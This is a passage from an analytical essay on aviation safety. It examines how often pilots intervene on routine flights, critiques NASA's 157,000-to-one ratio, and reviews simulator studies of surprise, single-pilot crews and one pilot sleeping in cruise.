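The crews of the first three flights had little in common, but they all kept finding better options. On TACA 110, the captain had chosen to ditch in a canal when, at about 1,500 feet, the first officer noticed a grassy levee beside it. They landed on the levee after a sideslip, a manoeuvre that loses speed by flying partly sideways, which pilots did not normally use in large airliners. The captain of SAS 751 came out of cloud at about 1,000 feet, gave up on a large field because it was too far away, and deliberately flew through treetops to slow the descent into a smaller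 one. The airline had no checklist for landing the MD-80 series without engines, so an off-duty SAS captain who had hurried to the cockpit extended the flaps gradually, using a checklist he had written for a different aircraft.

The researchers concluded that good communication and calm set these flights apart from the two that ended badly. On Tuninter 1153, the controller's English was poor, so the crew had to repeat requests, and one pilot began to pray. On TransAsia 235, the crew were confused and called for help only about a minute before the crash. Calm crews who talk to each other plausibly do better, but people who already know that a flight ended in disaster are also more likely to hear panic in its recording.

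Five flights are also too few to separate one explanation from another. Suppose some factor has no effect on survival but happens to be present in three of the five. It still has a one in ten chance of matching the three good outcomes exactly. Someone who checks seven unrelated factors of this kind has about an even chance of finding at least one perfect match:

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52

At least two other factors, aircraft type and the captain's experience, match the outcomes as well as communication does. The three flights with better outcomes were on jets and had the three captains with the most flying hours, while the other two were on turboprops.

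### The A320 pitch-down of October 2025

Hidden faults in flight-control software are still turning up. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancun to Newark pitched down in smooth air near Tampa. It lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four cabin crew suffered minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*. It looks like a small version of Qantas 72, except that the pilots did not have to recover the aircraft. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation bureau (BEA), states that the autopilot corrected the pitch-down after four or five seconds, and that the pitch-down probably happened while control was switching between two ELACs, computers that move the elevators and ailerons.

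On 28 November, Airbus warned that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data in these computers (Kammel and Philip, 2025, *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*). The SIDC, a Belgian centre that monitors space weather, doubted that the Sun was the cause. No burst of solar protons was under way at the time, and most of the experts it cited thought a cosmic ray was likelier. Either way, a particle had probably changed some bits in the computer's memory. Airbus also identified the design of the ELAC software as a possible contributor, according to the NTSB's preliminary text, which the blog Adam Report (2026) reproduced.

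AeroInside reported that the remedy was to replace that software version, L104, with L103+. According to Kammel and Philip, about 6,000 aircraft needed a fix, and most needed only a simple update in the cockpit. In the United States, the FAA required emergency changes to about 545 aircraft, and FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reported that airlines there largely avoided serious disruption.

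No airline could retrain all its pilots that quickly. Fitch's private practice with the throttles helped only the flight he happened to be on, whereas a software correction can reach every aircraft that uses the software. A mistake in the software also reaches all of them, and thousands of aircraft already had this one when Airbus found it after a single flight with minor injuries.

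## How often pilots intervene on routine flights

Accidents and dramatic rescues are rare in airline flying. Between 2007 and 2016, the world's commercial jets made 244 million departures and had 388 accidents, or about one for every 629,000 departures. Investigators examine accidents in detail, but researchers know much less about what pilots do on other flights.

The best-known statistic from accident investigations is that human error contributes to 70 to 80 per cent of accidents, and people often cite it as a reason to take pilots out of the cockpit. In the NASA presentation *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook (2019) gives the example of Uber's 2016 air taxi plan, in which the company treated full autonomy as the safest way to operate and aimed to reach it as quickly as possible.

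That conclusion depends on how many accidents pilots prevent, which accident records do not include. Suppose human error contributes to eight accidents out of ten, and flying without pilots would prevent all eight. Removing pilots would cut the total from ten to three if they now prevent one other accident, but raise it to 102 if they prevent 100.

The share of accidents attributed to human error can also rise when pilots are no worse than before. As the aviation website Code7700 points out, accidents caused by mechanical problems have become much rarer, so human error accounts for a larger share of those that remain. For example, if mechanical accidents fell from 50 a year to 10 while accidents involving human error stayed at 40, the human share would rise from 44 to 80 per cent.

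### Resilient performance

Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, looked for ways to study flights on which nothing went wrong. They used an idea from the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who calls a system resilient if it can keep doing its job in both expected and unexpected conditions by adjusting before, during or after a disturbance. Hollnagel divides this into four abilities, which the NASA team illustrated with things that pilots told them:

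- **Anticipate:** work out what may happen later, for example by asking early for a different runway because of the weather.
- **Monitor:** watch for signs that something has changed, for example by listening to what other crews tell the controller.
- **Respond:** adjust to the change, for example by slowing down to make room for another aircraft.
- **Learn:** use experience and pass it on, for example by announcing a bird strike on the radio so that the crew behind knows about it.

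Someone watching a flight can see a response fairly easily. Good anticipation is harder to see, because the problem may never appear.

The team also distinguished work as imagined, which procedures and checklists describe, from work as done, which is what people do. The two can differ widely. Holbrook and colleagues cite a study of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports with published arrival routes, which specify a path, altitudes and speeds. Only 12.4 per cent of the flights stayed within a mile of the path and 300 feet of every altitude restriction. Some of the others may have been avoiding storms, but flight tracks alone can't show which deviations were necessary.

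### Malfunctions on one flight in five

The main evidence on how often crews deal with problems comes from a working group of FAA and industry specialists that studied how pilots manage an aircraft's flight path with modern automation (PARC/CAST, 2013). The group reviewed 734 incident reports, 26 accidents and 20 major incidents, and interviewed eleven operators, six manufacturers and a training organisation.

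It also had data from 9,155 ordinary flights around the world, collected in Line Operations Safety Audits (LOSA). In these audits, trained observers accompany airline crews and record the threats the crews face, the errors they make and how they handle both. A threat is anything that can complicate a flight and might reduce its safety margins.

The observers recorded an aircraft malfunction as a threat on 20 per cent of normal flights. Bad weather was a threat on almost 60 per cent, and only one flight in ten went exactly as the crew had planned and entered it into the flight management system.

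PARC/CAST concluded that pilots frequently reduce risk and that the aviation system depends on them to do so. Pilots adapt to new instructions from controllers, avoid bad weather, and catch mistakes by colleagues, dispatchers and mechanics. They also make up for known weaknesses in equipment. For example, some holding patterns stored in flight management systems are wrong, and pilots are expected to check a pattern before they fly it. In some cases, regulators approve less precise or less rigorously designed equipment because they assume pilots will make such checks.

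A high rate of intervention therefore partly reflects how much work designers and regulators have left to pilots. Correcting the database would reduce interventions and make flying safer.

Most malfunctions are also routine. According to PARC/CAST, crews regularly manage them with checklists written for them, and cases with no checklist, or with several failures at once, are rare. The group's examples include Qantas 32 and a British Airways Boeing 777 that lost power in both engines on its final approach to Heathrow in 2008. Some interviewees feared that failures without a checklist were becoming more common, because manufacturers find it harder to test every combination of failures in highly integrated electronics.

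Malfunctions were a factor in 15 per cent of the accidents the group reviewed, or about four of the 26, which is a smaller share than on normal flights. This could mean that most malfunctions are harmless or that crews deal with them well. The accidents are also not a representative sample, because the group chose ones that involved managing the flight path. Manual handling errors were a factor in more than 60 per cent of these accidents.

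The audits also show how hard it can be to tell skill from luck. An approach is unstable if, for example, the aircraft is too fast or too high close to the ground, and airlines generally tell crews to abandon such approaches. But the observed crews abandoned only 3 per cent of them and landed safely from the rest, although in 10 per cent of those landings they exceeded a limit, for example by touching down slightly too far along the runway. Crews who abandoned the approach exceeded a limit 98 per cent of the time, for example by flying too fast for the flap setting. The crews who continued may have judged correctly that they could land safely, or they may have taken a risk that usually ends safely.

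### How NASA reached 157,000 to one

Holbrook combined the 20 per cent figure with two others in what he called a thought experiment. The numbers of departures and accidents came from Boeing, whose annual summary covers commercial jets heavier than 60,000 pounds. The human error figure, 80 per cent, came from a 2001 paper by Wiegmann and Shappell. These three inputs give the following table:

| | Flights without an accident | Accidents |
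|---|---|---|
| Pilots managed a malfunction, or human error contributed | 48,799,922 | 310 |
| Neither | 195,199,690 | 78 |

Dividing the first number in the top row by the second gives about 157,000. The same result comes from the number of flights per accident:

629,000 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 157,000

In *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), NASA's Human Contributions to Safety Team wrote that pilots had intervened to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every human error that contributed to an accident. The article appeared in the magazine of ALPA, a pilots' union.

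The inputs are less reliable than a six-digit result suggests. Wiegmann and Shappell gave a range of 70 to 80 per cent for civil and military aviation together, and their later book, *A Human Error Approach to Aviation Accident Analysis*, treats it as a figure "referred to in the literature". At 70 per cent, the ratio would be about 180,000. "Human error" can also include mistakes by mechanics or controllers, whereas the 20 per cent covers only malfunctions that pilots managed.

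The 20 per cent figure has also changed meaning as people have repeated it. PARC/CAST reported that malfunctions were a threat on one flight in five. In Holbrook's slides, pilots "intervene" to manage malfunctions on those flights. *Advancing Aviation Safety Through In-Time Safety Management, Resilience, and Learning* (Samu and Kiernan, 2025) states that pilots "must intervene" on about 20 per cent of flights to manage malfunctions or other abnormal situations. A minor fault that a crew noted and worked around could count as a threat, but few people would call that an intervention to keep the flight safe.

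### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio's biggest problem is that it compares malfunctions of any severity with only those errors that contributed to an accident. A fairer comparison would be between accidents prevented and accidents caused, or between all the malfunctions pilots handled and all the errors they made. The ratio leaves out the many errors that pilots or their colleagues correct, and others that turn out not to matter.

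It also doesn't show how many of the malfunctions would have led to an accident if nobody had responded. That share matters in deciding whether to replace pilots with a program. Suppose a program eliminated every accident involving human error and introduced no new kinds of accident, two assumptions that strongly favour it. Over 629,000 flights, it would prevent an average of 0.8 accidents but have to deal with malfunctions on about 126,000 flights. It would make flying safer only if, on average over those 629,000 flights, it missed fewer than 0.8 malfunctions that would lead to an accident without a response.

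| Share of malfunctions that would end in an accident if nobody responded | Share of these dangerous malfunctions that the program could miss and still break even |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 15,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 157 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 64 in 100 |
| 1 in 157,000 | All of them |

The values in the first column are guesses. The program would have to be extraordinarily reliable if the true share is near 1 in 10, but a mediocre one would be enough if it is near 1 in 100,000. The figure of 157,000 is therefore more useful as a break-even point than as a count of flights that pilots saved.

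Nobody has measured the true share of routine flights on which pilots intervene. Valerie Gawron, an engineer at MITRE, which runs the FAA's federal research and development centre, says the industry has never had broad measures of what happens when safety issues arise on commercial flights.

In many of the responses, pilots also just follow a checklist, which a program could often do. PARC/CAST did not report how many malfunctions on normal flights had no suitable checklist.

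NASA's team knew the calculation was rough and called it a "thought exercise". The team used it to argue that people who study only errors and failures miss most of what pilots do, and may design new systems without knowing which parts of that work they need to replace. The argument would still hold if pilots had prevented only a few hundred accidents in those ten years, because that would be about as many as human error contributed to.

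Pilots' unions have used the number to make stronger claims. *Understanding what goes well to deliver flight safety*, from the British union BALPA, presents it as a NASA estimate and argues that the true rate is probably far higher, because the calculation covers only malfunctions. Pilots do deal with many other problems. But if every flight that deviated from its plan counted as an intervention, the same formula would give more than 700,000 to one, and most of the added "interventions" would be events such as accepting a new route from a controller. The larger ratio would therefore be no better as evidence that pilots prevent accidents.

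### What pilots do on routine flights

For their 2019 report, Holbrook and colleagues interviewed 21 airline pilots at a US airport during breaks between flights. They asked each pilot to describe a specific unplanned or unexpected event from routine flying, then asked what the pilot had expected, noticed, done and learned.

The pilots often described balancing several goals. For example, controllers might want a steeper approach than usual to keep traffic moving, while the crew wanted a smooth one. Pilots put safety first, then weighed comfort, efficiency and helping others against each other. They described comparing the time they had with the time they needed, finding ways to gain more, and delaying decisions until they had more information. Crews use the same kinds of outer-loop judgement in emergencies, where the problems are much larger.

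The researchers did not ask pilots how often any of this happens, so the interviews can't show it. They did ask 12 control tower controllers, who had an average of 33 years' experience. Ten of the 12 said they showed resilient performance at least once in every session at their position, and nine said that at least once a week they made decisions that written procedures did not specify. But the researchers had given the controllers a presentation on resilience beforehand, which may have encouraged them to see it in their own work.

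The controllers also explained why such behaviour rarely appears in safety reports. They regarded adapting to everyday problems as "what they get paid to do", so few would think of reporting it. Reporting systems do not encourage such reports either. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary reports from pilots and controllers, had 14 categories for what went wrong and 17 for the main problem, but only four for what controllers did about it.

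The team then looked for traces of these habits in flight recorder data. In one analysis, they used 500 flights that were too fast at 1,000 feet on approach and 500 that were not. They trained a neural network to recognise the conditions that tended to precede excessive speed. Then they searched the flights that ended normally for moments when the estimated risk rose and fell again, which suggested someone had corrected the problem early.

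They described two such flights. In one, the target speed was higher than usual for that stage, and the risk fell sharply after the crew lowered it. In the other, the aircraft was descending unusually fast and gaining speed until the pilot reduced the rate of descent. Lowering a target speed is a simple outer-loop action, but the recorder can't show whether the first crew had noticed a developing problem or made a routine speed reduction a little late. Two examples also can't show how common such corrections are.

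The team also studied 980 departures from Barcelona. Before take-off, pilots have to move the rudder, ailerons and elevators through their full range to check that they work, but they can choose when. On 478 of the flights (49 per cent), they did it at the same corner, while turning onto the taxiway beside the runway. The researchers suggest that by this point pilots could see the queue of aircraft and had little navigating left to do. This is reasonable evidence that pilots time their tasks to suit their workload, but not that the timing prevented any accidents.

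Samu and Kiernan want airlines to use this kind of analysis during the flight itself. For example, software might warn a crew early enough to abandon an approach that was becoming unstable. They acknowledge that false alarms and the difficulty of verifying machine learning could be obstacles. They argue for collecting more data from routine flights but present no new measurements of what pilots do on them.

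A survey could gather such data from many more pilots than interviews can. *The Contribution of Pilots to Resilience in Normal Operations. Part II*, a November 2024 NASA presentation by Billman, Hobbs and colleagues that focused on briefings, reported on two groups of airline pilots, of 25 and 65, who answered questions about passenger or cargo flights they had made. Relatively few of the flights had gone exactly as originally planned, which fits the LOSA finding of one in ten, and the pilots had routinely anticipated changes and adapted to them. These results are preliminary because the main aim was to develop the survey.

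### Grading an intervention

Counts of interventions would be more informative if the severity of each one were also recorded. *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale*, a talk by Joslin to flight-test specialists, proposed a scale for this. It resembles the scales test pilots already use to rate an aircraft's handling and their own workload. The pilot answers yes-or-no questions that lead to a single number.

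The number depends on whether the pilot faced a normal, abnormal or emergency condition. Each condition has two scores, one for responses that followed the published procedure and one for responses the pilot had to adapt or invent. This distinction addresses one of the main weaknesses of the 157,000 figure, because a program could more easily take over responses that came straight from a checklist.

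Joslin tried the scale on reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A search for words related to "automation" and "intervention" found 139 reports, which Joslin read to remove irrelevant ones. Joslin gave a score of one to a report in which an aircraft reached 270 knots at 7,000 feet, where the US limit is 250, and the pilot had to slow it down. A case in which the aircraft would have exceeded one of its own speed limits scored three. A case in which the flight director showed that the aircraft was correctly lined up, but the pilot had to intervene to avoid missing the runway entirely, scored five.

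The scores ranged from one to five, with a roughly even split between normal and emergency interventions. The split is weak evidence about routine flying, because people choose which events to report and nobody checks the reports for accuracy. The scoring rules also raise some grades by counting any intervention during take-off, departure, approach or landing as an emergency intervention, even a small correction.

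Joslin left out cases in which pilots corrected their own or each other's errors, or in which a pilot or controller caught the other's mistake. This makes sense for the study's purpose, which was to find gaps in automation, but it means the scale can't measure whether pilots prevent more harm than they cause. Joslin expects regulators to require AI systems to be at least as safe as the people they replace, and wants test pilots to record every time they have to step in, so that engineers know what to improve and which tasks still need a person.

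Observers could apply a scale like this on ordinary flights, including those that needed no intervention. If LOSA observers had graded every malfunction in their 9,155 flights, they would have had about 1,800 flights to assess. If they had judged that none would have ended in an accident without the crew, the true share could still be as high as 1 in 600, at 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a share above 1 in 157,000 would take about 470,000 flights with malfunctions, or more than two million observed flights.

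## What simulator studies show about surprise, monitoring and smaller crews

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers who regard people as unreliable automate every task they can and leave people the rest, which tends to include the hardest tasks. People also have to watch the automation and take over when it fails, even though they have had little recent practice.

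This implies that pilots' skill at the controls will fade if they rarely fly by hand. Their ability to work out what is happening should fade too, because people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often. Pilots should also be poor at monitoring, since even a motivated person struggles to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. The most reliable automation may require the most training, because it gives operators so few chances to practise.

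Observers on routine flights can't easily test these predictions, because they have to wait for something to fail. In a simulator, researchers can give many crews the same failure and can also remove one of the pilots.

### Which skills fade

Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots still scanned their instruments and controlled the aircraft fairly well, even if they said they seldom flew by hand. They had much more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step, or recognising instrument failures.

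Bainbridge's prediction therefore held better for outer-loop skills than for inner-loop ones. This is worse for safety than the reverse would be, because airliners still leave the outer loop to people. But the researchers did not follow the same pilots over several years, so the experiment is better evidence that outer-loop skills were weak than that they had declined.

An earlier experiment by the same group, *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), tested whether training carries over to events that pilots don't expect. Eighteen airline pilots faced stalls, wind shear near the ground and engine failures on take-off. Their responses were correct and similar when these events came in the form familiar from training, but less appropriate and highly varied when the same events came unexpectedly. A pilot can evidently pass a check by recognising the exercise,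 which is a reason to be cautious about any test in which crews know what is coming.

Practice at handling surprises may help. *Managing the Unexpected* (Werfelman, 2023), written for the Flight Safety Foundation, reports a small study in which airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to signs of unreliable airspeed. Test pilots deal with odd aircraft behaviour as part of their job, but people who react quickly may also be more likely to become test pilots.

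### Startle and surprise

Startle and surprise are different reactions, although people often use the words interchangeably. Startle is a reflex set off by something sudden and intense, such as a bang. Surprise is the response to a mismatch between what someone expected and what they perceive. It can come from something quiet or from the absence of an expected signal.

According to the research that Sarter and colleagues reviewed, startle usually disrupts movement for only 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, and for about 1.5 seconds at most. Its effects on thinking can last 30 seconds and sometimes 60, as attention narrows to whatever caused the startle. Surprise tends to last longer than the startle reflex. It also narrows attention, and it often causes confusion and makes operating procedures hard to remember.

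In one simulator experiment, startled pilots were about five seconds slower to abandon an approach when they reached the height at which they had to decide. An aircraft descending at a typical 700 feet a minute sinks about another 58 feet in that time, and on many instrument approaches the decision comes only 200 feet above the ground. Neither age nor total flying hours affected the delay.

Landman and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of surprise separately by having 20 airline pilots recover from a stall they expected and one they didn't. The pilots all knew the recommended recovery, but they had more difficulty following it when the stall surprised them.

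The same group later tried to train pilots to manage the reaction with a routine called COOL, for "calm down, observe, outline, lead". The pilot relaxes for a moment, looks over the situation, analyses the problem and then chooses a course of action. Landman and colleagues tested it with events such as cargo sliding towards the tail, or a flap on one wing failing to extend. Sarter and colleagues report that pilots who used the routine made better decisions, but that some found it too elaborate for a real startle.

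The routine takes time, and whether it is worth the delay depends on the failure. If it took ten seconds (an invented figure), a crew with a fuel imbalance in cruise could easily spare them, but an aircraft descending at 1,500 feet a minute would lose 250 feet. Landman and colleagues suggested shortening the routine by having only the monitoring pilot do the "observe" step while the other pilot flies. A pilot alone in the cockpit could not divide the work this way.

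### Taking one pilot away

NASA and the FAA tried to measure what pilots contribute to safety by comparing crews of different sizes. Thirty-six male pilots from five airlines formed 18 crews and spent two days in a Boeing 737-800 simulator, flying from Denver to Albuquerque with storms along the Rocky Mountains. The experimenters simulated six kinds of failure: a hydraulic leak, a broken generator drive shaft, the loss of both generators, unreliable airspeed, a fuel leak and a runaway rudder trim.

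Some crews had two pilots throughout. In others, the captain rested at first, unable to see or hear what was happening in the cockpit, and could not rejoin the first officer until two minutes after the failure or the call for help. Other pilots flew alone. The cockpit was standard, with no new equipment to replace the missing pilot.

The published results for three of the failures come from six runs in each arrangement:

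| Result | Two pilots | One pilot resting at first | Single pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydraulic leak: average time to start the right checklist | 0.9 minutes | 3.4 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| Drive shaft: ran the right checklist first | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Both generators: went to the airport with the best weather | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Flying pilot's workload, hydraulic leak (0 to 100) | 35 | 29 | 53 |
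| Flying pilot's workload, drive shaft | 47 | 42 | 67 |
| Flying pilot's workload, both generators | 64 | 65 | 74 |

The hydraulic leak was the simplest of the three, because a warning light led directly to a checklist. Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, found that crew type made a statistically significant difference to how soon pilots started the checklist. If crew type had no effect, differences this large would arise about three times in 1,000. But the experimenters had imposed two minutes of the delay in crews with a resting captain, and without those minutes these crews were about as quick as two-pilot crews.

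The failure had disconnected the autopilot, so the single pilots had to fly by hand while they looked for the checklist. Two of them lost track of what the aircraft was doing. One meant to hold altitude but selected a different mode, and the aircraft lost almost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds. "I was convinced I was in a different mode", the pilot said afterwards. The other was so busy with the failure that the aircraft descended 12,000 feet over nearly ten minutes with no autopilot engaged and nobody flying it. The descent caused no harm because the aircraft was well trimmed and stayed within its clearance.

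Bringing back a resting pilot caused a different mistake. One captain returned to find the checklist open on the first officer's lap, assumed the first part was done, and carried on from there, so nobody switched off an overheating hydraulic pump. The pump could have burned out or started a fire.

### Finding the right problem, and the right airport

Kramer, Etherington and colleagues simulated a broken drive shaft in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure*. The failure set off many warnings at once, three of which had checklists. The important checklist disconnects the drive from the engine to prevent further damage and possibly a fire. Two-pilot crews started with it three times as often as the other crews did.

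That comparison is weak because there were so few crews. Five of the 18 crews chose correctly. If crew type made no difference, at least three of those five would still be two-pilot crews about 18 per cent of the time. Two of the six two-pilot crews never ran the right checklist, so having a second pilot did not guarantee a correct diagnosis.

The loss of both generators was much harder. It left the crew with no autopilot, no weather radar, and flight instruments on the left side only, powered by a battery guaranteed for only 30 minutes. Denver, the departure airport and the obvious place to go, had thunderstorms and cloud down to 500 feet, while the cloud base at Grand Junction, Colorado, was 10,000 feet. Crews could learn about the better weather there by searching their paperwork or asking air traffic control, much as a crew can ask the cabin about a fire.

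All six single pilots quickly decided on Denver without looking for a better option. Three of the two-pilot crews went to Grand Junction. In *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Dual Generator Failure*, Etherington, Kramer and colleagues describe a crew whose captain was resting. That crew took the longest of all to decide, then flew to Santa Fe and landed after 48 minutes, well beyond the battery's guaranteed life.

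This is some of the best evidence that a second pilot improves outer-loop judgement. A second pilot could plausibly help, since the single pilots had to choose an airport while flying by hand. If crew type made no difference, there would be only about a 2.5 per cent chance that all three crews that reached Grand Junction had two pilots. However, the researchers measured many things, and one of them was likely to show a pattern like this by chance. On two early runs, the controller also failed to mention Grand Junction when the script required it, and more crews might have gone there if it had been mentioned.

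The landings were poor in all three groups. Every crew's approach was unstable at some point below 1,000 feet, and almost all of them flew about 20 knots too fast. The usual speed marker had failed, and a small mark on the speed display at 20 knots above the proper speed may have misled them. One single pilot and two crews with a returning captain landed hard enough to collapse some tyres. One single pilot forgot the flaps and touched down at 200 knots.

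These results seem to conflict with the finding that manual skills last, but basic control may survive without practice while the ability to do this much harder task does not. These pilots had hand-flown through turbulence at night for most of half an hour, and then had to follow the approach without the flight director's cues. Total experience did not ensure good performance either. One newly hired first officer was among the best performers, and a captain with many hours was the worst, which fits Bainbridge's emphasis on recent practice.

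Even two pilots could not manage the less obvious effects of the failure. The air-conditioning units that keep the cabin pressurised kept switching off, and pilots needed to reset them each time. Most crews said aloud that they expected trouble with cabin pressure, but none reset the units, and 17 of the 18 crews lost cabin pressure. This was a knowledge-based problem, and the main checklist did not include the necessary steps.

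### Workload and six pilots per group

The single pilots reported the highest workload after each of these three failures, but none of the differences was statistically significant. People vary widely in how they rate their own workload, and with six pilots in a group even a large gap can be due to chance. *Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018), an account of NASA's overview of the experiment, reports that single pilots' workload was significantly higher when the researchers combined the data from all six failures.

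Pilots also generally rated safety as acceptable with two pilots, though less clearly so after the worst failures, and unacceptable with one. Opinions of the arrangement with a resting pilot varied widely, and some pilots thought it could reduce fatigue. These ratings are useful as professional opinion, but they could be biased because the pilots knew which arrangement they were in and most would care whether airlines adopt it.

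According to NASA's overview, every crew landed safely, including the single pilots, although "safely" is a generous description because some collapsed their tyres or briefly ran off the side of the runway. These results also give little assurance about rare disasters. If six out of six single pilots land safely after a hydraulic leak, the true failure rate could still be as high as 39 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

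NASA's team concluded that airliners would need substantially redesigned automation before they could fly with fewer than two pilots. The experiment supports this for the cockpit they tested, that of the 737-800, which lacks the electronic checklists and system diagrams of newer aircraft. Etherington and colleagues thought these would probably have made the generator failure much easier to handle. The experiment showed how much work the second pilot does in a cockpit built for two, but it didn't test how much of that work a better cockpit could take over.

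### A pilot asleep for two and a half hours

Manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs), a more limited change than single-pilot operations (SiPOs). Two pilots would be on board, but one would sleep during part of the cruise while the other flew alone. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as the present arrangement. The results are in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), which gives the opinion of the research institutes that did the work, not EASA's.

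The researchers reviewed earlier studies, interviewed companies, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. They used an Airbus A320 simulator to study sleep, fatigue and boredom, and an A350 simulator to study normal flight and failures. Then they went through a list of situations, from a conversation with air traffic control to a fire, and asked what would change if one pilot were asleep.

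One pilot already flies alone for short periods, for example while the other takes a permitted nap. European guidance limits these naps to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. In the simulator experiments, the resting pilot was away for 150 minutes, about five times Bainbridge's limit for watching a quiet display.

The pilots who flew alone in the A320 simulator found the work comfortable but boring, and 80 per cent of the crews reported high levels of fatigue. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Low workload can evidently be a problem too. In Gao (2024), 57 pilots rated their workload on low-visibility approaches and found flying in a crew more demanding than a monitoring role. Pilots' ratings of how hard monitoring feels are weak evidence of how well they do it.

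#### Noticing that the pilot is unwell

A pilot usually notices quickly if a colleague collapses, but may take longer to notice confusion or drowsiness. In an older simulator study that Rutten and colleagues cite, this took between 30 seconds and four minutes, with an average of 90 seconds. Rutten and colleagues looked for equipment that could do as well as a second pilot and found none. Cameras can track a pilot's eyelids, but may be unreliable in some lighting or with sunglasses. Software can spot illogical inputs, but in cruise a healthy pilot may make no inputs for a long time.

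A member of the cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes. If a pilot became incapacitated at a random moment, the next visit would be 7.5 minutes away on average, five times as long as a colleague took to notice in the experiment. Cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

Pilots in the project's survey noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours, according to *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), a companion report on single-pilot airliners. At that rate, it would occur in about one in 200 rest periods of 150 minutes. The pilots were relying on memory, and the survey did not define "subtle", so the figure probably includes a lot of ordinary tiredness.

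Complete incapacitation is far rarer but more dangerous. Between 1980 and 1989, US investigators recorded 51 cases on scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot landed safely every time. Another 32 cases on charter and similar flights led to 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. Some small aircraft can now land themselves after a pilot collapses, but a person or an automatic system still has to detect the collapse.

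#### Checking each other, and waking up

Two pilots also check each other's decisions. In the A350 experiment, one pilot handling a medical emergency in the cabin alone chose the wrong airport to divert to. The mistake was noticed only after the other pilot returned and they went through the options together. Software could make predictable checks, such as whether an entered altitude matches a clearance, but Rutten and colleagues found no existing technology or procedure that could replace a colleague for all decisions.

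The sleeping pilot can't help immediately. People think less clearly just after waking (sleep inertia), for up to 35 minutes. In the A320 experiment, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one of them had just been asleep. However, few crews took part, and by the time the fire started, the woken pilot had been awake for up to three minutes and was already in the cockpit. The crews did report that it was hard to work as a team again.

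In a real emergency, pilots might not follow a rule that excludes a pilot who has just woken from decisions. Most of the pilots in the A350 simulator found the rule difficult to follow, especially if the captain was the one who had just woken. Pilots also judge their own recovery badly, so letting them decide when they are ready would not solve the problem.

If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The resting pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask in that time. The pilot flying alone would also have to stay strapped in for longer than the two hours or so that healthy pilots go, on average, between trips to the toilet.

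### "Not demonstrated" and "unsafe"

Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is different from finding that the arrangement is less safe. Their experiment on sleep inertia found no loss of performance but was too small to rule one out. The evidence on detecting incapacitation is more clearly negative, because existing equipment does this worse than another crew member.

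In several places, the researchers could not judge the manufacturers' solutions because they had not been given the details. Nobody outside the companies can rely on equipment they have not been able to examine, even though it might work very well. In aviation, the company seeking approval normally has to supply the evidence.

Pilots' unions see the research as a reason to stop the move to smaller crews. ALPA's *Two Pilots Always on the Flight Deck* cites the NASA experiment as evidence that single pilots are so busy that they drop tasks and make mistakes, which compromises safety. The union had already called reduced crews a gamble in *A Gamble with Safety* (2024), a year before the European reports. Its reading of the experiment is fair for today's cockpits, at least when something fails, although crews with two pilots also made errors. The reading goes too far if it means that no future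 cockpit could do better, because NASA did not test one in which new equipment did the second pilot's work.

Manufacturers argue that the cockpit would change along with the crew. They propose automatic avoidance of other aircraft, automatic emergency descents, systems that monitor the pilot, and an autopilot that remains available after failures. Several of these address problems in the experiments. If the autopilot had stayed on after a hydraulic leak, the single pilots would not have had to fly by hand, which is when two of them lost track of the aircraft. Manufacturers can also point to small jets such as the Cessna Citation 525, which EASA has approved for a single pilot provided certain equipment is fitted. But an airliner accident could kill ten or a hundred times as many people, which is one reason the rules for large aircraft are stricter.

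Airlines would save money if long flights could carry fewer pilots, but Rutten and colleagues expected no such saving unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, and they found no sign that this would happen. A more direct benefit might be better-rested pilots, since each would have more time to sleep, but the study could not determine whether they would be less tired.

Industry interest in single-pilot flying extends beyond the cruise phase. *Single-Pilot Airline Operations* reports that most major manufacturers and avionics suppliers were working towards single-pilot aircraft, and suggests that developing the aircraft may be the easy part. In Europe, EASA set up a rulemaking task on extended minimum-crew operations, and the 2025 reports provide evidence for it. EASA rules, however, require two pilots on commercial flights in jets and in any aircraft with more than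 nine passenger seats. In 2018, the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have supported research on single-pilot cargo aircraft, but Congress dropped the provision from the final act. US airline rules also require at least two pilots.

### What a simulator leaves out

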